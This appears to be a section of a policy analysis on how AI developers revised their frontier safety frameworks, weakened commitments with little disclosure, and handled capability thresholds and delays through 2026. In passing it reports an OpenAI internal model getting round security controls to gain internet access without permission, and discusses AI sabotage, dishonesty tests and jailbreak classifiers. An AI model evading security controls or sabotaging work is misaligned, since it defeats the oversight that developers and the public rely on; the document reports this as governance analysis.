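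But Anthropic had changed what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. It now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker or simpler measures as long as these gave the same level of assurance. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found no mention of this change in Anthropic's own account of the revision. Anthropic kept part of its commitment to pause. As late as version 2.2, it promised to pause training if the model became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security before that security was in place.

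Anthropic did explain many of its other changes. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic now thought the level of ability it had first chosen didn't require those safeguards, so reaching it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research, and extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

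Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy updates, and in the October 2024 entry it admitted four small failures to follow the old policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. The new policy gave the company more time between tests and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

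The "bad rule" explanation fits most of this well. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody yet knew how to predict a precise buffer. Those reasons don't involve competitors and would apply even to a company with no model to release. Still, a company that misses a requirement, decides that no harm followed and then relaxes the requirement is following a pattern that can go wrong, and NASA treated its eroded O-rings in much the same way.

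### Two changes before ASL-3 took effect

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, to its model Claude Opus 4. It had relaxed two rules in the two months before.

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its online log, Anthropic listed the added threshold but not the dropped promise.

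The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch, when Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard already made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised, so the standard no longer had to stop an employee with the skill to steal the model's weights.

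Anthropic argued that neither group mattered much to the dangers that ASL-3 addressed. It mainly feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to get help with weapons, and it thought a jailbreak that works on every question was a likelier route to that than theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. For the risks from automated AI research, it worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

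This argument is reasonable, but one thief could give many people an unguarded copy, so the small number of employees who could steal the model doesn't limit how many people could misuse it. Anthropic also cited no new evidence and didn't mention competitors. Its argument relied only on facts the company already had when it wrote the standard in October 2024.

Of Anthropic's revisions, this one comes closest to moving a threshold to fit a release date. But outsiders don't know whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by 22 May. If it could, the change didn't affect the launch. Anthropic also published the revision with a marked-up copy showing every change.

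### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic split its policy into two parts in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One part sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

Anthropic promised to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its own plan and its recommendations for developers differ most for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe, including a team backed by a leading state and malicious staff, up to the developer's own chief executive. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security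 research, records of all its critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports on the results. These may all help, but Anthropic doesn't have to complete any of them before it trains the next model. In effect, it kept the safeguards it had already built as commitments and turned most of the harder ones into recommendations.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that have crossed the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the risk well, it will delay until it matches them.

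When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) described three problems with the old one. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available.

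Second, governments had moved slowly, although Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which had reported that nobody can yet protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic had left most of the higher levels undefined. It says it could have defined them to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

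These are specific lessons, and a company learning from experience should be able to cite evidence like the laboratory trial. But they count mainly against the levels that Anthropic had yet to reach. Anthropic reported that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, and that the need to comply had led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions. The case for dropping the pause was a forecast that later levels would be much harder to put in place.

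The other main reason was competition, since Anthropic expected that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Its promise to delay when it is in the lead fits this explanation, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead, and the promise doesn't apply when the evidence is unclear. The company also acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

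The timing and direction of Anthropic's changes give some support to the escalation reading. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed an AI research threshold, but that this was increasingly hard to rule out. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold. By Zhu's count, the revision changed, moved or removed 60 existing commitments and weakened 56 of them. If Anthropic had only been correcting mistakes, it would probably have found more rules that were too loose.

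Alongside the weaker commitments, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't promise to reach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system with the people it pays to do the same work. So the company can make progress without a binding rule. But it chooses goals it expects to achieve, and missing one doesn't stop a release.

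### Was it a broken promise?

Critics called version 3.0 a broken promise, and the earlier policy's wording gives them some support. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That description doesn't suggest that the commitment would lapse if competitors were less careful.

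Anthropic can answer that it had always called the policy a living document, followed its own procedure for changing it, and acted before the commitment required it to pause. But the currency traders in the study by Heimer and colleagues could also move their loss limits at any time until the price reached them. If a company can rewrite a promise at any time before it applies, the promise commits the company to little more than announcing the change.

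The promise had also benefited Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Some of them may have relied on the pause commitment, just as the gamblers in one of Heimer and colleagues' experiments seem to have relied on limits they could break.

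Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues that the rigid rules were design flaws and had become a "sacred cow". The "sacred cow" complaint describes a company escalating its commitment to a rule, which can happen. The three-month testing rule, which led to rushed tests, was a minor example of a rule that made safety work worse.

But a precommitment works only if people don't reopen it whenever it becomes inconvenient. If staff feel unable to question a rule, it may be badly designed, or it may be working as intended. To tell which, we would need to find cases where following the rule was very burdensome and protected nobody. The pause commitment offers no such case, because Anthropic dropped it before the situation the company feared had arisen. The pressure on risk assessments that Karnofsky has described is equally a reason to worry about rigid rules and about leaving everything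 to judgement.

Williams and Freund fall between the two sides, since they favoured the open change but saw a cost in giving up the rule. Much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic would have done if the rule had required a pause. If it would have paused, the public lost real protection in February 2026, but if it would have found a way round the rule, the main loss was the embarrassment Anthropic would have faced for doing so.

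Anthropic's leaders have not returned to the old position. In November 2026 Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models that month. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after announcing the release pause, the current version of the policy was still 3.4, from July.

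### The AI research threshold keeps moving

Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0, mostly in small ways. Some changes made it stricter. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it has removed material from a published report, but also let it share the complete reports with as few as 200 employees. Anthropic had previously promised them to all staff with regular security clearance.

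The most important changes concern the thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy had one threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In version 3.0, Anthropic described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress. The company described its changes as mostly clarifications. Zhu traced them and found that four of the policy's 61 commitments had become weaker, none had become stronger, and Anthropic had added one.

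In version 3.4, Anthropic made the comparison more demanding again. AI progress must now be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the quickest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. The company must also find it plausible that automation is largely responsible for the speedup. Alternatively, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

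Because of the second comparison, AI can double the rate of progress without meeting the threshold. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power together used to make AI development nine times as effective each year. Doubling that rate would mean fitting two years of progress into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Now suppose human researchers are running out of ideas and would manage only a factor of 3 a year by themselves, but AI keeps progress at a factor of 9. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since 3 × 3 is 9, but progress is no faster than it used to be.

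Anthropic reasons that the trend may well continue in this case without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. That aim is sensible, but the threshold leaves out a situation in which a company has come to depend on AI for most of its progress, which could be dangerous for other reasons. The policy partly covers this gap with a separate threshold for AI systems that have enough access and independence to sabotage important work.

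The timing of the new definition, which took effect on 8 July 2026, also invites suspicion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic would have had little reason to announce this if it had rewritten the definition to avoid ever crossing the threshold. The announcement may have been easier to make because crossing the threshold no longer required a pause.

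### Revisions at other companies

OpenAI replaced the 2023 trial version of its framework in April 2025. It announced that it could now adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Zhu identifies two other changes that OpenAI's list of changes left out. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but it now treated outside evaluation as optional. It also said that new versions of a model it had judged to be below its "High" threshold, such as compressed or further-trained ones, would ordinarily need no extra safeguards.

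Competition explains the first change, which OpenAI tied directly to what rivals do, but it explains the others less well. The exemption for modified models could be a sensible correction, because a compressed copy will rarely be more dangerous than the original, although further training can add skills the original lacked. Making outside testing optional looks less like the result of learning, and OpenAI gave no reason for it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

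Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025. Its earlier threshold for AI research was a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to "historical rates", with no number. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with removing the only figure in this one. The new version also let the company consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed. In version 3.1, from April 2026, by contrast, more of the changed commitments became stronger than weaker.

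By February 2026, the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed for comparisons with competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added these provisions within the previous year, while Anthropic had given an existing escape clause a much larger role. This is the best evidence in the frameworks' wording for the view that competition explains the changes. One company's exception can also help justify another's, because each developer can now point to rivals whose rules allow them to do less.

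In its first framework, Meta committed not to release a model with "high" risk and to work on reducing the risk to "moderate". In its April 2026 version, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" and said so in its list of changes. The new rule still requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Meta also added 57 commitments, far more than any other company added in one revision. A company determined to remove obstacles to releasing its next model would be unlikely to add so many, although a new commitment can be as weak as a promise to consider something.

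Meta had been less open in March 2025, when it replaced the framework file on its website without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, but Meta deleted "match or" in the replacement.

xAI has never published an account of any revision. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its December 2025 version included a numerical limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI models contradict what they believe to be true. That was a lax limit, but anyone could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. Since xAI gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it had learned that the test was poor or expected a model to fail it.

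### How much of this do companies disclose?

To measure these changes, Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. He traced 710 instances of a commitment across twelve pairs of successive versions, and counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow. He counted a change from "will" to "may", for example, but not rewording that left a sentence's force the same.

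Companies materially changed, moved or removed 306 existing commitments, and 75 percent of those changes made the commitment weaker or took it out of the framework. Zhu then checked whether a reader would learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. In February 2026, for instance, Microsoft switched from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve months. In its list of changes, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" to fit its legal obligations. A reader would learn that the timing had changed, but not that reviews could become less frequent.

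Of 392 material changes, including new commitments, companies said nothing about 118 and partly announced another 134, mentioning the type of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change. Zhu's strict measure counts both groups as silent, for a total of 252 changes, or 64 percent. His lenient measure counts only the 118, or 30 percent.

| Revision | Changed commitments that became weaker | New commitments | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
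|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |
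| xAI, February 2025 | 100% (one change) | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI, August 2025 | 63% | 7 | no account | no account |
| xAI, December 2025 | 25% (four changes) | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI, June 2026 | 71% | 10 | no account | no account |

*Results for each revision that Zhu traced. Weaker commitments include those that a company removed or moved to another document. The silent shares cover all material changes, including new commitments.*

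Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of 86 material changes. It left out, for example, that the company would no longer keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for this one, which is the largest.

Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this resembles what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation displays its formal rules to outsiders and is quieter about loosening them. He doesn't claim it was deliberate, since the people who write these accounts may be proudest of what they have added. Self-justification could have the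 same effect, because people who describe a change generously to themselves will probably do the same in public.

However, the gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, with 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings silent. Companies were about as likely to mention weakenings in some form as strengthenings, but more likely to be vague about weakenings. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, most of them from a few revisions.

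The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every one of them made a framework stricter, weakenings would be a little under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted 54 mixed changes as weakenings, though each made a commitment weaker in one respect and stronger in another. If all 54 counted as strengthenings instead, the share of weakenings would fall from 75 to about 58 percent. Each commitment counts once, so dropping a promise to pause counts as much as holding fewer meetings.

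Zhu did much of the coding with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies he was studying. He reviewed many of the results himself, but no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codings matched closely on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but much less on whether a company had announced it fully or only in part. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient figure fell from 53 to 30 percent, which makes it the less reliable of the two. If Claude's coding was biased towards Anthropic, the bias isn't obvious in the results, since Anthropic's 2026 revision has one of the highest shares of weakened commitments.

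The idea that companies were simply learning doesn't easily explain Anthropic's February 2026 revision or OpenAI's 2025 revision, in which more than nine in ten changes to existing commitments loosened them. It fits Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2026 revisions better, since each tightened more existing commitments than it loosened. Competition might explain why companies gave up promises that are hard to keep, such as pausing, but it is a weaker explanation for why they gave up easy ones, such as telling readers plainly what has changed.

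The other five developers in Zhu's collection, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia, had not published a second version of their frameworks. This is weak evidence of greater resolve, because none of them has been among the leaders in building the most capable models, and a company has little reason to rewrite a rule that has never constrained it.

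## What have companies done when a model neared a threshold?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards applied as a precaution. It could no longer make a good case that the model would be of little use to an amateur trying to build a chemical or biological weapon, though it hadn't established that the model was dangerous either.

Anthropic acted on the doubt, which is how an if-then commitment should work when the evidence is ambiguous. A company trying to avoid its own rule could have ordered more tests instead. It would have waited a long time for an answer, because nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic's safeguards were ready, so it could keep its promise and launch its product on the same day.

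### What the rule got people to build

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company's models became harder to jailbreak than they would have been without such a policy. Researchers developed "constitutional classifiers", separate AI systems that screen for dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

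Once the classifiers were invented, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decided which customers should be exempt. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. The people involved had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal backed by the leadership, some of them would have prioritized the work and others wouldn't, and the models would have stayed easy to jailbreak.

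Anthropic also published a report on why its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky recalls that when staff have since proposed changing the filters, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is close to the process accountability that psychologists have studied, and the staff know about the audience before they decide.

The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky calls this a good bet, but worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from routine security.

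Karnofsky also recalls that staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. If he is right, Anthropic probably couldn't have met that reading of the standard by 22 May. That makes its amendment of a footnote eight days earlier, to exempt all sophisticated insiders, look more important. The launch may therefore include both the best example of a framework driving safety work and an example of a company fitting a rule to a release date.

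Karnofsky's account of the benefits has weaknesses. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he has a reason to credit them, and no one can observe what Anthropic would have done without one. He concedes that he is unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved all the effort it received, and that the researchers might have had more useful work to do.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as "High" in biology under its own framework, a level it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI turned on the safeguards for that level although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached it.

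Two competitors with differently worded rules both responded to an ambiguous result with caution, which is evidence against the view that developers always read borderline evaluations generously. But neither had to withhold a product to do so. In the earlier calculation, a developer declares its model dangerous more readily when doing so is less burdensome, and by mid-2025 both companies had already developed most of the required safeguards. These cases show that companies will switch on protections they have ready, but not what either company would have done if the protections had been a year away.

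### Pressure not to find a danger

Anthropic expected to face that harder case. A model that crossed the company's next thresholds for weapons or AI research would have needed protection from hackers working for a state. In February 2026, the company's leaders thought it had a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

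Karnofsky describes two effects on Anthropic. Preparing for the higher levels never had the urgency of the work on ASL-3. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste their time, or they could improve security bit by bit and hope that they wouldn't have to meet the requirement soon. There was also "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure and wanted to be rid of it.

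This testimony comes from a single insider who wanted the policy changed. Karnofsky had been pushing to replace it since February 2025, three months before ASL-3 took effect, and the pressure was one of his main arguments. His admission still deserves some weight, because it is unflattering to his employer and matches how loan officers behaved when a downgrade would have brought closer supervision. His reassurance deserves less weight, because people whose judgement has shifted under pressure usually think they are being reasonable, and outsiders haven't seen most of the evidence behind Anthropic's decisions.

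If Karnofsky's description is accurate, it counts against one version of the escalation hypothesis, in which a company becomes more committed to a rule and spends heavily on the impossible safeguard. Anthropic's staff seem instead to have drifted away from the rule.

Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That may be true of goals, but an exit rule exists for the case in which nobody can build the safeguards in time. An unachievable requirement is therefore not necessarily badly chosen, and may correctly indicate that the company should stop.

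He also doubts that the threat of a pause made the old policy effective. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered that goal met resistance. Anthropic completed a red-teaming goal in October 2026, eight months after it dropped the pause commitment, which fits this view. However, the company had chosen that goal partly because it had "moderate confidence" of success.

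### The AI research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic made its most important declaration since ASL-3, about AI that speeds up AI research, to investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus dated 10 November, describes a planned sale of about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

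Zinner traced what Anthropic wrote about the threshold in successive versions of the prospectus and in other documents. Together with the outside review by METR, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Leading indicators pointed to a speedup of "less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | First prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
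| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

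Anthropic's August statement that the speedup was "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but the margin was tiny. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speedup of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version might have imagined 1.2 or 1.5, and METR thought that version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had presented its judgement in the way that suited it best, but the judgement was defensible. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

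Readers also couldn't follow the trend from one report to the next, because Anthropic updated its definition of the threshold between its previous report and its *Risk Report* (2026).

METR's fuller investigation mainly found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, compared this finding with the wording of Anthropic's policy. She concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic announced its own determination four days later.

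Outsiders can't check either conclusion very well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen.

The most obvious reason Anthropic made the declaration, even with the share sale only days away, is the law. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, a much larger penalty for silence than critics of a voluntary framework can impose. METR had also just told the public that the threshold was close or had already been crossed. And declaring had become easier, because since February it no longer required a pause. The policy instead calls for measures such as using AI to look for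 threats from insiders, including AI systems.

The declaration may have been good news for some investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. On that reading, shareholders are paying for the same ability that triggers the safety rule.

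This episode supports Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once a finding no longer forced it to stop. But it is a single case, and preparing the prospectus might have led Anthropic to make the same admission under the old policy, which would then have required it to halt or to change its rule in front of its new investors.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

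In 2026 the leading developers limited or delayed several models. The mildest restriction was on who could use them. When Anthropic introduced its new flagship model in November, anyone could buy Claude Fable 5.2, a version with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for a separate version, Claude Mythos 5.2.

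The restriction on biology fits Anthropic's continuing promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, but the restriction on hacking doesn't follow from any of the company's published thresholds, which concern chemical and biological weapons, AI research and sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic also gave up less by restricting the model than it would have by shelving it, since it could still sell the restricted abilities to approved customers.

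*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two decisions that required greater sacrifices. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

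Of the delays in 2026, the release pause looks most like the result of an exit rule. Anthropic had promised to maintain its protections against biological and chemical misuse, and a product with weaker classifiers might have broken that promise. But Amodei referred to the standard "that we believe more capable models require", which sounds like a new judgement about what the next models needed.

The pause also came shortly after Anthropic completed its automated system for finding jailbreaks. A better system would find more holes in the classifiers, so the work on safeguards may have given the company a reason to pause. This is a guess based on the timing, but if it is right, the work had the opposite effect from the one suggested earlier, in which staff come to see finished safeguards as permission to proceed.

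OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models got round security controls and gained internet access without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Like Denver when it retreated from its baggage system, OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong. The delay shows that a leading developer can interrupt its programme when the evidence is vivid, but it gives little support to capability thresholds, which are supposed to make a company act before an incident.

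### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. This delay is separate from the release pause, although some news reports described it as a delay to the release of a finished model.

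*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage of Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was pausing pretraining. Anthropic had recently decided that the next generation of models would need better alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) and security than it could then provide. It wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the pause proactive and said it wasn't prompted by a safety or security incident, or by credible concern about one. Anthropic may extend the pause if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

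*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff in recent months to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from teams that train models or run them for users. Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This may be a stronger sign of commitment than the delay, because a company can restart a training run on the planned day more easily than it can recall a hundred people who have begun other work.

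Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence against the theory that investors force AI companies to press on. It is also weak evidence against Karnofsky's forecast in February that a pause by one company would make it look deluded and help its rivals raise money, although he had a longer and more alarming pause in mind. It reflects only one morning's trading in a newly listed company, and investors may have been reacting to Amodei's proposals for legislation or to the hint of a much more powerful model. Six weeks is also a short wait for anyone who expects profits years from now.

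Shareholders who disliked the delay would also have had trouble stopping it. Under the structure in the Anthropic prospectus, the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. An AI developer with ordinary shares might have less freedom to wait.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

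Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, but suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

The two views are compatible because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Staff can keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the next model will benefit from whatever they find. This continued research matters because, by Cotra's estimate, AI now speeds it up.

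AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Because AI mostly helps with the algorithms, they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, in which case the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discovery two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra suggests it may now take about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

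If each researcher does ten weeks of work in a week, a six-week delay gives them time for what used to take sixty weeks. This overstates what they will achieve, because experiments still need computing power, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. But it suggests that a company that delays training may lose sales and prestige while barely slowing the growth in its models' capabilities.

The delay could still be worthwhile. Its purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal, and Lifland's figure doesn't measure that. If the next model's weights are much better protected in January than they would have been in November, the public gains something even if the dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

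Other critics objected to the strategy behind the delay. Lifland would rather halt AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic pushes its competitors both to build more powerful AI and to be responsible, and that the safety standards it is setting are too low to make this worthwhile. On this view, a six-week wait is compatible with escalation of commitment, because the company is improving the details of a programme it should be reconsidering. Amodei disagrees about the programme because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small.

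### Did a promise cause the delay?

Anthropic's original promise to pause can't have required the delay, because the company had removed that promise nine months earlier. The policy in force included two conditional promises to delay, one for when Anthropic has a clear lead and one for when its competitors are handling the risk well. Amodei said that the leading companies are a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic had no clear lead. In the passage announcing the delay, he didn't mention either promise or the threshold that the company had declared met 20 days earlier.

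He did say that Anthropic had set a higher standard for training the next model and had delayed because it fell short. But the company had adopted that standard only "recently", when its managers knew which model they were about to train and roughly how good their security was. So although the standard resembles an exit rule, the delay was an ordinary decision to wait. A precommitment would have bound the managers to a limit that earlier colleagues had set before the money was at stake.

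Anthropic's delay therefore weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop voluntarily, because the company postponed a major training run without an incident, a regulator's order or an agreement with its rivals. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had advocated a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that the company wouldn't slow down alone. The delay also weakens the claim that only a binding rule will make a developer stop, because Anthropic waited after giving up the rule that was supposed to make it do so.

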